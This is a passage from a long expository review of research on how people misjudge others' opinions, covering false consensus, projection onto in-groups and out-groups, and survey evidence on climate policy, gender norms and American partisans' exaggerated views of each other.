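Payment alone cannot explain why the bias persisted at Brown but vanished at Bonn, because the Bonn students who saw only their payoffs could earn the same 15 euros and still showed the bias. Seeing the strangers' answers cannot explain it alone either, because Krueger and Clement's students at Brown could see them too. A habit of sticking to a first guess also cannot explain the difference, because the Bonn students readily revised theirs.

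The most plausible explanation combines payment, credibility and prominence. A person's own answer comes to mind without effort, while other people's answers affect the guess only if the person notices them and thinks them worth using. The Bonn students who saw the choices plainly were learning about real people in the same room, with money at stake. Krueger and Clement's students learned about a stranger from a database or imagined meeting 20 people, and had nothing to gain by thinking hard. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the bias comes from poor processing of information that isn't prominent, not from self-centredness. None of these experiments varied payment, credibility and prominence separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

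Van der Heijden, Nelissen and Potters, in *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, found that people's guesses about others' opinions on a political question followed their own opinions. Engelmann and Strobel report that this tendency weakened when participants received arguments about the issue and payment for accuracy, but that the payment made the guesses less accurate.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see a count of others' opinions. They have to infer those opinions from remarks, silences and behaviour, much as the Bonn students had to infer choices from a payoff. The condition in which the bias returned is therefore probably the better guide to how people guess in everyday life.

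### Projection onto in-groups and out-groups

In the experiments so far, participants mostly judged people like themselves or the public at large. Robbins and Krueger found, across 48 studies, that people project less onto out-groups than onto in-groups. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, give the average correlations between people's ratings of themselves and of the group as .46 for in-groups and .13 for out-groups. Squaring these figures shows that self-ratings account for about 21% of the variation in ratings of an in-group and less than 2% for an out-group.

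People projected their own views more strongly onto in-groups that experimenters had created than onto real ones. This makes sense if people use themselves as a guide when they have nothing better, since they know little about a newly created group. Experiments with such groups therefore probably overstate how much people project onto groups they have known for years.

The excess that Krueger and Clement measured also does not extend to groups people don't belong to. In an earlier study, Krueger and Zeiger asked men and women to estimate how many people agreed with personality statements. Participants showed a truly false consensus effect when judging the general population and their own sex, but not when judging the other sex.

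When people project little onto an out-group, they must base their guesses about it on something else, which may also be inaccurate. In two papers published in 2004, the psychologist Daniel Ames argued that the more people feel that a person or group is generally like them, the more they project and the less they rely on stereotypes. For example, a nurse guessing how many other nurses worry about money will probably draw on her own worries, but if she is guessing about bankers, she will probably draw on what she has heard about them.

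Ames's evidence includes experiments as well as correlations, so it supports the claim that perceived similarity causes the shift. The shift can affect accuracy because people judge how similar a group is to them overall, then use that judgment to predict its views on particular questions. The nurse may be right that bankers are unlike her on the whole and still share their worry about school fees. If she has switched to the stereotype, she won't use her own views even on the questions where they would have helped, and her accuracy will depend on how accurate the stereotype is.

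Riketta and Sacramento tested whether cooperation or competition between two groups affects projection. Students read about fictitious work groups in a business in one experiment and about real psychology departments at two universities in the other. In both, they judged the out-group as more like themselves when they believed that the groups cooperated. Perceived similarity between the groups did not explain the result, so rivalry seems to have its own effect. In an earlier study by Riketta, students who saw conflict between their own subject and business administration described business students as the opposite of themselves, while those who saw little conflict described them as similar.

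These experiments show what makes people project more or less, but they provide little evidence about when projecting less would be a mistake. Fictitious work groups have no real traits, so researchers cannot check whether ratings of them are accurate.

### What student samples and chosen items leave out

Nearly all of these participants were undergraduates, and researchers sometimes compared their estimates with the views of a different population. Among the Brown students in Krueger and Clement's second experiment, 61% agreed with the statement about criticism, compared with 47% of the national sample. A student who gave the correct figure for fellow students would therefore have overestimated national agreement by 14 percentage points. Some apparent misjudgement may come from students using what they know about other students to answer questions about adults in general.

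Students at one university also live among people of similar age and education, and the experiments often gave them unfamiliar choices, such as whether to wear a sandwich board, where few people know what their peers would do. On a question such as abortion or taxation, adults have heard arguments and polls for years, which should reduce the weight they give to their own view. They have also had years to form loyalties and choose whom they spend time with, which may increase it. Experiments on students can't show which influence is stronger.

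The choice of items affects the results even more directly. Krueger and Clement left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agree with. Projection helps most on such lopsided questions, so leaving them out made it look less useful than it would be over a wider range of statements.

*Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*, by Welborn, Gunter and colleagues, reports a brain-imaging study of 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers first asked candidates about 155 social, political and personal issues, and accepted only those whose answers differed from the average student's by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale on at least 90 issues. They then tested each participant on issues where that person's view differed by at least this much. This let them tell projection apart from accurate guessing, since someone with typical views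 who projects them will also be right. But because each participant's own view was a misleading guide on every question, the average error in such a study would not show how far projection misleads people on issues in general.

### Imagining another person's perspective and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing an obvious remedy for relying too heavily on oneself, which is to imagine the other person's perspective. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict a spouse's preferences in activities and products. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and compared their accuracy with that of participants who received no such instruction.

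Most people questioned beforehand expected that telling participants to take the other person's perspective would make them more accurate. The instruction produced no consistent gain, and if anything accuracy fell slightly, while participants sometimes became more confident. They did rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Similarly, the Bonn students who saw their group's choices plainly stopped giving too much weight to their own, but guessed no better.

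In the final experiment, Eyal, Steffel and Epley let some participants learn the other person's views by talking to them. This improved accuracy, but imagining the other person's perspective did not, as in the earlier experiments. People who only imagine someone's perspective rely on what they already believe about that person, so they can miss facts that a conversation can supply.

Most of the tasks were about one person at a time, so they don't show how perspective-taking affects guesses about what share of a group holds a view. Asking people what they think is also harder when the subject is a group. A husband can ask his wife, but a voter can't question the several million supporters of another party, and the few the voter knows may not be typical.

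## Surveys comparing public opinion with guesses about it

Surveys can include the adults whom student experiments left out, and can cover opinions that people have held for years. Researchers usually ask a sample of people for their own view on an issue and for their guess at what share of some population holds that view, then compare the average guess with the share who reported it. Some researchers don't ask for people's own views and take the true share from a separate poll. This shortens the survey, but leaves no record of what each guesser thinks.

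### Errors across 81 papers

Bursztyn and Yang collected 81 papers of this kind published after 2000, mostly in economics and finance, with some from leading political science and psychology journals. The papers measured 434 perceptions, such as what Swiss students think other students give to charity, and 53 of them had enough data for the main analysis.

When guesses within half a standard deviation of the truth count as correct, most people were correct on only 20% of the perceptions. On more than 30% of them, over three-quarters of people were wrong.

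The rule is stricter than it sounds. If the standard deviation is that of the guesses, and the guesses follow a bell curve centred on the truth, only 38% of them fall within half a standard deviation of it, so even an unbiased crowd would fail to reach a majority. In a few cases the rule is very lenient. Nearly everyone met it on some questions about income because the standard deviation there was so large.

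The direction of the errors is therefore better evidence of a shared mistake. In only a tenth of cases, roughly equal numbers of people guessed too high and too low. In about 80% of cases, the larger group outnumbered the smaller by more than 1.5 to 1, and in almost half, by more than 2.5 to 1. In Europe, three times as many people overestimate the share of immigrants as underestimate it, and in the United States, more than 11 times as many do.

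Bursztyn and Yang also checked whether the errors could be noise from careless or confused answers. Inattentive people tend to answer near the middle of a scale, so they should be right most often when the truth lies there, but this pattern did not appear. People were wrong about equally often whether they estimated percentages or absolute amounts, and whether or not researchers paid them for accuracy. In the few studies that recorded confidence, more confident people were more often correct. Errors were also no more lopsided when the truth was far from the midpoint. This counts against rescaling, the tendency to pull an uncertain percentage toward a middling value, though the test is rough because it compares questions as different as income and child vaccination.

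Eight of the papers, five of them about Democrats and Republicans, measured guesses about an in-group and an out-group on the same question. On more than half of these questions, more people were correct about the in-group. For example, Democrats were 42% more likely than Republicans to correctly estimate how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Guesses about out-groups also varied more from person to person and were more lopsided.

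Seventeen papers recorded people's own answers as well as their guesses. People usually thought that others in their group resembled them. Among the Swiss students, for example, giving to a charitable fund correlated at .38 with the estimated share of other students who gave. The correlation for out-groups was negative, so people tended to see the other group as their opposite. In the laboratory studies, the out-group correlation was weak but positive (.13). The difference may arise because many of the out-groups in the surveys were political opponents, and researchers often asked about issues that divide them. None of these correlations shows which way the influence runs, since people may also adopt views they believe are popular.

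Bursztyn and Yang found papers by searching for words such as "beliefs" and "perception", but also "bias" and "misperception", and then followed up the works that those papers cited. They included any paper that measured beliefs about others in the field, whether or not it was about error, but they accept that journals may prefer to publish papers that find misperceptions. Two papers on American political camps also supply 100 of the perceptions in the main comparison, roughly a third of the total. The finding that most people are right only a fifth of the time therefore reflects the subjects that researchers have chosen to study, and probably overstates how often people misjudge others in general.

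### Support for climate policy

Climate policy provides some of the clearest cases of people mistaking a majority for a minority. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the answers with polls by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, which had used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

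| Opinion | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| A "Green New Deal" of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% |

The other policy would require all electricity to come from renewable sources by 2035. The published table gives inconsistent figures for this policy. It lists 66% support and an average estimate of about 40%, but a difference of only 22 to 23 points, which would fit if actual support were 62%.

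For each item, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Many guesses were close to 50% or 25%, although 75% would have been much more accurate. Democrats, Republicans and independents all estimated that fewer than half of Americans held each opinion.

People who described themselves as very liberal underestimated support by 22 points on average, and those who described themselves as very conservative underestimated it by 33. Education made almost no difference. People who had left school without a diploma were off by 28 points, and people with doctorates by 27. On the two items that allowed a comparison, people's errors about their own state were as large as their errors about the country.

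Sparkman and colleagues argue that the wording of the policies cannot explain the gap between actual and guessed support, because an attractive description should raise both equally. But this is true only if people can predict how strongly the wording will sway others. The survey described the Green New Deal as a plan to "produce jobs and strengthen America's economy" and did not mention its costs. Someone who based their guess on the quarrels over the plan in the news, rather than on this description, would have guessed lower, and part of the gap would then come from the wording.

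Researchers used the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 to ask a similar question of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was below the actual share in every country, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. People tended to guess higher in countries where more were willing, with a correlation of .73 between the actual and estimated shares. A newer study, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found a similar gap in Brazil, where people underestimated an 88% consensus on climate change by about 21 points.

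People who tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income don't have to do it, so their answers don't show that 69% of the world would pay. The answers are still somewhat informative, since in an American sample people who said yes donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no.

Kevin Tiede and colleagues used actual donations as the benchmark. They asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it (Milligan, 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*).

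| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

People slightly underestimated how many others would say yes, and greatly overestimated how many would pay. So someone who expects few others to act on climate change may be right, even if wrong about what others say. According to *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, which reports five experiments with 5,081 people, the general way people estimate proportions can explain both underestimates and overestimates.

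### Women's work and leadership

The climate surveys asked mostly about popular opinions, but *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) covered two opinions with very different levels of support. The study used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries between September 2020 and February 2021. Each person heard one of two statements, that women should have the freedom to work outside the home or that the government and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. The person agreed or disagreed, then estimated how many of 100 men and how many of 100 women in their country would agree.

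| | Freedom to work | Priority in hiring leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Actual support, average of countries | 91% | 67% |
| Average error in guesses | −21 points | −9 points |
| Error in guesses about men | −29 points | −18 points |
| Error in guesses about women | −13 points | Less than 1 point |
| Countries that overestimated support | 0 of 60 | 20 of 60 |

The first column is less informative than it looks. In the United States every respondent supported women's freedom to work, and in the Netherlands 99.8% did, so nobody there could guess noticeably too high. Even random errors would have produced an underestimate.

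Support for giving women priority ranged from 28% in the Czech Republic to 94% in India. Czechs overestimated support by 18 points, and Indians underestimated it by 30. Across the 60 countries, people tended to guess too low where the policy was popular and too high where it was not.

People may claim to support women's rights because they think they should. If so, guesses about their views could be more accurate than the survey answers they are compared with. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some respondents how many people "will say that they agree" and other respondents how many "will truly agree", and got almost the same answers. The interviewer's sex made no consistent difference to people's own answers. In a separate experiment with 1,006 Americans, 35% supported giving women priority when asked directly, and 32% did when a random procedure hid each person's answer from the researchers.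 The difference was not statistically significant. Together, these results are good evidence against dishonest answers, although the hidden-answer test covered only one of the 60 countries.

About 65% of people exaggerated the difference between men's and women's support, as Maria did with the two parties in the earlier example. They usually knew that women were more supportive than men.

### How false consensus and underestimated majorities coexist

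In nearly every country, people who agreed with a statement gave higher estimates of its support than people who disagreed. This is the false consensus effect. Yet about 80% of people overestimated how many others held the minority view on freedom to work, and about 70% did so on hiring leaders. The invented guesses about Bergman's films also showed both patterns.

Bursztyn and colleagues account for it with a simple formula. For a person who knows nothing special about the issue, it treats the guess as the sum of three parts:

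guess = *T* + *λ*(50 − *T*) ± *γ*

Here *T* is the true percentage that supports the view, *λ* measures how strongly people pull their guesses toward 50%, and *γ* is the number of points by which they shift their guesses toward their own side. Supporters add *γ* and opponents subtract it.

As an invented example, suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *γ* is 5 points. If 80% of people support a policy, the pull toward the middle takes off 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, which leaves 62%. Supporters then guess 67% and opponents 57%. Since supporters make up 80% of the population, the average guess is 65%.

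| True support | Supporters' guess | Opponents' guess | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 65% | −15 points |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0 points |
| 20% | 43% | 33% | 35% | +15 points |

Supporters guess 10 points higher than opponents in every row, so the false consensus effect is constant. But the average error changes from −15 to +15 as the true share falls. Both sides underestimate the majority in the first row and overestimate the minority in the last.

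Projection also makes the average guess more accurate here. Without it, everyone in the first row would guess 62%, which is further from the truth than the actual average of 65%. Supporters in that row still underestimate their own side by 13 points, while opponents think 43% of people share their view when only 20% do, so only the opponents show false consensus by the textbook definition.

In the American climate survey, too, conservatives gave lower estimates of public support than liberals did, and both groups' estimates were too low. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) points out that homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, cannot easily explain this on its own, because it could also lead supporters to overestimate support.

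Bursztyn and colleagues fitted their formula to the 60 countries, adding a term for exaggerated differences between men and women. This term and the pull toward the middle were enough to reproduce the main patterns. False consensus was widespread but had little effect on the averages. The formula doesn't explain why people overestimate how many others hold minority views. Possible causes include news coverage that gives both sides equal time, outdated impressions of what most people think, and uncertainty about numbers.

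The formula does not fit every subject. In 11 of the 125 countries in the climate survey, half the population or less was willing to give up 1% of income, so a pull toward 50% should have made people there guess too high, but they also guessed too low. People seem to have been pessimistic about this question in particular, or to have pulled their guesses toward a value well below 50%.

### Guesses about how opinion has changed

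People also form views about whether public opinion is changing, and may support or oppose a law partly for that reason. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, tested how well Americans know these trends. As Adam Mastroianni explains in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, each person in a nationally representative sample of 943 saw 20 of 51 questions that pollsters had asked at least ten years apart. They estimated how Americans had answered each question the first time and the most recent time.

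The average estimate of the change in public opinion was wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. People overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they thought the share of Americans who wanted less immigration had risen from 42% to 56%, when it had fallen from 42% to 35%.

Older people were as biased as younger people, even about decades they had lived through. People who agreed with an opinion made much the same errors as people who disagreed with it, so projection explains little of the error. A second study found that people overestimated how far opinion had moved in a liberal direction, especially on issues they strongly associated with being liberal or conservative. Mastroianni and Dana suggest that people rely on a stereotype of the past as very conservative.

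In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data and reached a much more favourable conclusion about people's accuracy. The correlation between estimated and actual change across questions was .71. It was .71 and .72 in two other datasets, which had 98 and 74 questions. Across the three datasets, about 70% of the people who thought an opinion had changed got the direction right, compared with 50% expected by chance. In Mastroianni and Dana's data, 99% of individuals tended to give larger estimates for opinions that had changed more.

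The two papers differ mostly over which kind of accuracy matters. Each question in the first study had about 370 answers, so even a small average error could be statistically significant. If individual estimates of the change had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, an average that was 3 points off would count as biased. The figure of 49 out of 51 therefore gives little information about how large the errors were. But errors can also be large when the correlation is .71, as Maria's guesses showed. The public's impressions are a fairly reliable guide to which opinions have changed most, but not to whether a minority has become a majority, which people got wrong on more than half the questions.

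Vartanova and colleagues found that people's impressions of how opinion had changed were less accurate on a few issues, such as gun laws and climate change. They suggest that people infer how opinion should have changed. After many mass shootings, for instance, it seems logical that support for gun control would have risen.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Mastroianni and Dana found their topics by asking 150 people to name issues on which American opinion had changed in the past 50 years. These people could easily have named issues on which they wrongly believed opinion had changed, but would not have named issues on which they rightly believed it had stayed the same. This probably raised the proportion of questions on which people overestimated the change. It is less likely to have affected the ranking of the questions, since Vartanova and colleagues found the same correlation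 with two other lists.

The climate surveys have a similar problem. Sparkman and colleagues asked only about opinions that a clear majority held, so the guesses had more room to be too low than too high. Tiede and colleagues asked about eight climate policies, including some restrictive ones that few people supported. Milligan reports that people underestimated support for the popular policies and overestimated it for the unpopular ones. A researcher who had asked only about the restrictive policies would have concluded that people overestimate public support for climate action.

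How a result sounds can also depend on whether researchers ask about support or opposition. In the invented example, people who think that 65% support the policy must also think that 35% oppose it, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that people underestimate support or that they overestimate opposition. The error is 15 points either way, but its sign changes, so an average of signed errors over several questions depends on how researchers worded each one. If they ask about support for one such policy and opposition to another, the two errors cancel out.

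Sparkman and colleagues chose policies that matter for cutting emissions, and Bursztyn and colleagues chose subjects under active debate in different parts of the world. Both choices were reasonable, but neither produced a representative sample of the things people guess about one another, so the average errors of 20 or 30 points apply to those questions and not to people's guesses in general.

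## Surveys of what party supporters think the other side believes

Most research on what party supporters think their opponents believe comes from the United States, where two large parties make it easy to identify the opponents.

Some researchers ask people where the "typical" Democrat or Republican stands on an issue, and others ask what percentage of the party holds a view. Answers about typical supporters are harder to score for accuracy, because one respondent may picture the average Republican voter and another an activist.

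### Views on policy

According to The Penn Gazette, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra, in a study published in 2016, compared voters' own positions on issues such as immigration and the capital gains tax with the positions voters attributed to typical Democrats and Republicans. The two parties' supporters disagreed, but much less than voters thought.

*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) reports a survey by More in Common, an organisation that tries to reduce political division. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,100 American adults for it in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements, and Democrats did the same with seven others. Each side then estimated what percentage of the other had agreed, and independents estimated the percentages for both. The tables give the answers that Yudkin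 and colleagues counted as mainstream.

| View held by Republicans | Actual | Democrats' estimate | Independents' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly controlled immigration can be good for America | 85% | 52% | 65% |
| Racism still exists in America | 79% | 51% | 56% |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | 70% | 41% | 47% |
| Sexism still exists in America | 66% | 47% | 52% |
| Government should do more to keep guns from bad people | 65% | 47% | 53% |
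| Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| People are right to worry about climate change | 46% | 44% | 47% |

| View held by Democrats | Actual | Republicans' estimate | Independents' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false that most police are bad people | 85% | 48% | 54% |
| Proud to be American, despite the country's flaws | 82% | 54% | 60% |
| Men need protection from false accusations of sexual assault | 74% | 45% | 51% |
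| Against completely open borders | 71% | 38% | 48% |
| Law-abiding citizens should have the right to bear firearms | 68% | 44% | 50% |
| Against America being a socialist country | 62% | 37% | 46% |
| Against abolishing the immigration enforcement agency, ICE | 53% | 40% | 45% |

Yudkin and colleagues call the opposite answers "extreme". On average, Democrats thought 53% of Republicans held extreme views, but the actual figure was 34%. Republicans thought 56% of Democrats did, but the actual figure was 29%. The label is questionable because most Republicans gave some of these answers: 52% declined to call Donald Trump flawed, and 54% did not think people were right to worry about climate change. Democrats estimated both figures almost exactly.

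The estimates vary much less than the actual shares. Democrats' average guesses run from 41% to 52%, while the true figures run from 46% to 85%. The gaps are therefore widest where a party is nearly unanimous and almost vanish where it is evenly split. Rescaling, in which people pull their guesses toward a middle value, could produce this pattern. Since all 14 shares were 46% or higher, it would nearly always make opponents look more extreme than they were. But in nine of the 14 cases, people mistook a majority view among their opponents for a minority view, and pulling a guess toward 50% can't take it past 50%. Rescaling would therefore explain the whole error only if people pull their guesses toward a value well below 50%.

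The wording may also have widened the gaps. Few people would reject "properly controlled" immigration or accept "completely" open borders. A Democrat who thought about Republicans' general attitude to immigration and paid little attention to the words "properly controlled" would have underestimated how many Republicans agreed. Sparkman and colleagues' climate questions had the same weakness.

The report soon drew criticism, and Stevens (2019) defended it in *The Perception Gap*, a post for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of opinion in universities. Stevens wrote that the report's findings match more than two decades of research on many kinds of sample. This agreement makes it unlikely that an unusual sample produced the results, but it doesn't answer objections to methods the studies share, such as asking people to estimate percentages. Stevens also concluded from the survey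 that Americans know which positions the parties typically hold. The survey could not test this, because no statement went to supporters of both parties.

### Partisanship, news, education and friends

Yudkin and colleagues sorted their respondents into seven political types they had identified in an earlier study. The average gap was 33 points for Progressive Activists, the type furthest to the left, and 35 points for Devoted Conservatives, the type furthest to the right. It was only 10 points for the Politically Disengaged, who had the least education and knew the least about politics. Yudkin and colleagues argue that difficulty with numbers therefore can't be the only cause of misperception, since the least educated would then have done worst.

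Disengaged people may instead have done well because they projected ordinary opinions onto everyone, and the survey asked mostly about views that a majority of the party held. Someone who knew nothing about either party, but held the mainstream view on every statement and guessed 67% each time, as the formula for a single observation recommends, would have had an average gap of about −1 point for Republicans and 4 points for Democrats. If this explanation is right, the accuracy of disengaged people on these questions doesn't show that they understood either party.

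People who followed public affairs most of the time had an average gap of 28 points, compared with 18 for those who followed them some of the time and 10 for those who did so only now and then. After controls for income, education, age, gender, ideology and partisanship, readers of Breitbart News, a right-wing site, had a gap 11 points wider than that of non-readers. The gap was 8 points wider for readers of left-leaning sites such as Slate and the Huffington Post, and 6 points narrower for viewers of the traditional television networks. People who had shared political content on social media in the past year had an average gap of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who had not.

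Education made a difference only among Democrats. Their average gap rose from 9 points for people without a high school diploma to 34 for people with a postgraduate degree, while the figures for Republicans were 35 and 31. The 9-point figure is unreliable because only 3% of the 936 Democrats, about 28 people, had no diploma. The overall trend among Democrats was statistically significant but modest, with a correlation of .19 between education and the gap.

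Yudkin and colleagues suggest that friendships help explain the trend, since educated Democrats more often said that almost all their friends shared their politics. Democrats with such friends had an average gap of 23 points, compared with 18 for those with mostly unlike-minded friends. That 5-point difference is too small to explain most of the 25-point difference between education levels. Interest in politics may matter more. Yudkin and colleagues' analysis of education controlled for income, political leaning, gender and age, but not for how closely people followed the news, and educated people probably follow it more closely.

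Oshinski's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* summarises More in Common's later work. In a 2022 study, 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, but Democrats guessed 35%. 92% of Democrats thought that schools should teach every student how the country's founding documents furthered freedom and equality, but Republicans guessed 45%. In a study of religious groups, 4% of Evangelicals called their party their most important identity, while other Americans guessed 41%.

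More in Common also found in 2024 that inflation was the top issue for both parties' supporters. Many Americans thought that Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy and that Republicans cared most about immigration. This mistake is easier to interpret than an error in estimating a percentage, because respondents only had to say which issues came first.

### Moral values

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) surveyed 2,212 American visitors to a research website about five kinds of moral concern. Two, avoiding harm and being fair, are about how to treat individuals. The others are loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. One question was how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone did something disgusting. Participants answered some parts for themselves, some as a typical liberal and some as a typical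 conservative.

The table gives conservatives' average score minus liberals' on the relevance questions, which used a six-point scale. A positive number means that conservatives cared more.

| Concern | Actual difference | Liberals' estimate | Moderates' estimate | Conservatives' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.57 | −1.78 | −0.97 | −0.58 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −2.02 | −1.14 | −0.99 |
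| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

All 15 estimated differences were in the right direction, but only the conservatives' estimate for harm was also about the right size. Liberals estimated the difference in concern about harm to be three times its actual size. Across all the questions, the average estimated difference was 1.41 points and the average actual difference was 0.57.

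Graham and colleagues thought that people asked about a typical liberal or conservative might have pictured someone who follows the party line, so they also compared the estimates with the answers of participants who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale. These extreme groups differed by 0.98 points on average, which was less than the difference people estimated between typical liberals and conservatives.

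Participants also exaggerated the views of their own side. Liberals overestimated how much liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives underestimated how much conservatives do. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, and the conservatives among them may know more liberals than most conservatives do, which might have made conservatives look more accurate than they are. Comparing the guesses with answers from a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people showed a similar pattern of exaggeration.

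People sometimes get the direction of a difference between the two sides wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports research on moral dilemmas in which following a rule, such as a ban on killing, may lead to a worse outcome. Liberals and conservatives each thought their side was more sensitive to moral norms, but their own judgments showed no reliable difference. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences, which neither side expected.

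*Illusory interparty disagreement* reports a similar mistake about hate speech on social media. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which kinds of posts to censor. But Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking white people, and underestimated how often they would remove posts attacking Black people, Jews or Palestinians. People seem to get the direction of a difference wrong mainly when the real difference is small or absent, and they assume the difference they expect.

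Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked about acts that nearly everyone condemns, including embezzlement, animal abuse, wrongful imprisonment and watching child pornography. In one survey, about 700 Americans estimated what percentage of each party approved of such acts, guessing on average 23% for opponents and 13% for their own party. In a separate survey of 641 Democrats and Republicans, fewer than 5% approved, according to the researchers' Scientific American article, *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*.

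People overestimated approval among supporters of their own party by at least 8 points, so much of the 18-point error about opponents probably reflects a general tendency to overstate small percentages. The remaining 10 points are specific to opponents. Paying half the participants 50 cents for guesses within 5 points of the truth did not significantly lower the estimates. Some approval may also go unreported, since few people would admit to a pollster that they accept child abuse, but this is unlikely to explain why the error was larger for opponents.

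### Commitment to democracy

Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, ran two YouGov surveys in 2021 with 2,200 Democrats and Republicans in total. Respondents rated how important four principles were to them, from 0 to 100: elections without pervasive fraud, equal legal and political rights, government agencies that don't punish political opponents, and criminal investigations of officials without political interference. They then estimated how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate each principle.

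The table compares each party's own ratings with its opponents' estimates, which follow from the differences and ratios that Pasek and colleagues published.

| | Own rating | Opponents' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, first survey | 90 | About 49 |
| Republicans, first survey | 89 | About 57 |
| Democrats, second survey | 91 | About 46 |
| Republicans, second survey | 89 | About 51 |

People's estimates for their own party were within about 3 points of the truth. They used the top of the scale for their own party, so a general reluctance to give high numbers can't explain why they placed their opponents near the middle. On average, strong supporters put the two parties about 42 points apart, and weaker supporters about 25.

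Supporters' own ratings may not be the right benchmark for these predictions. It is easy to praise fair elections in a survey, and Pasek and colleagues acknowledge that some people may give up such principles when power is at stake. The surveys also took place within months of 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the election result. A Democrat who gave Republicans a low score may have been thinking of what some Republicans had done, and a Republican who believed that Democrats had stolen the election may have scored them low for a similar reason. Their predictions could therefore be closer to how opponents would act than to how opponents answer a survey.

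The parties may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Pasek and colleagues note that supporters of laws that make voting harder often present them as protecting elections. Two people can therefore both rate election integrity at 90 while each believes the other's party is destroying it.

The error matters for behaviour if people relax their own standards because they expect opponents to cheat. Pasek and colleagues asked whether respondents would support tactics such as redrawing electoral districts in a possibly illegal way. People who saw a bigger difference between their own party's commitment and their opponents' were more willing to accept such tactics. This held for Republicans in both surveys but for Democrats only in the second, and more weakly. The link may also run the other way, with some people thinking badly of opponents to excuse their own side.

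### How supporters think the other side sees them

The surveys described so far asked what opponents think about policy, morals or democracy. Meta-perceptions, or beliefs about what opponents think of one's own group, are harder to form because opponents have had less occasion to state those views than their views on taxes. In a passage that Bownds (2020) quotes, Moore-Berg and colleagues distinguish these beliefs, which can be false, from negative attitudes, which can be offensive.

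In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2020) ran seven experiments and one survey with 4,282 people. Participants consistently overestimated how negatively the other group viewed their group's behaviour. The bias appeared in several kinds of competition but not in cooperation. In American politics, people whose estimates were further off believed more strongly that the other party was deliberately obstructive.

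Lees and Cikara found the same pessimism when people estimated the reactions of an unnamed group or of members of their own group. Part of the error therefore does not come from how people see opponents. People may overestimate how harshly anyone would judge their group.

In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (2020), Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people once and a convenience sample of 2,707 people more than once. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other (saw each other as less than fully human) to an equal degree. Pasek and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, report that each side severely overestimated the other's hostility.

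The pattern also appears outside the United States. *The general fault in our fault lines* (Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a political division that mattered in each place. People's beliefs about their opponents were again too negative.

*Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) reports a milder result from a survey that questioned 4,389 Americans both before and after the 2020 presidential election. People rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would rate theirs.

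| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' actual rating of Republicans | 19 | 22 |
| Republicans' actual rating of Democrats | 18 | 21 |
| Share of people who guessed too cold | 59% | 67% |
| Median error toward coldness | 4 points | 7 points |

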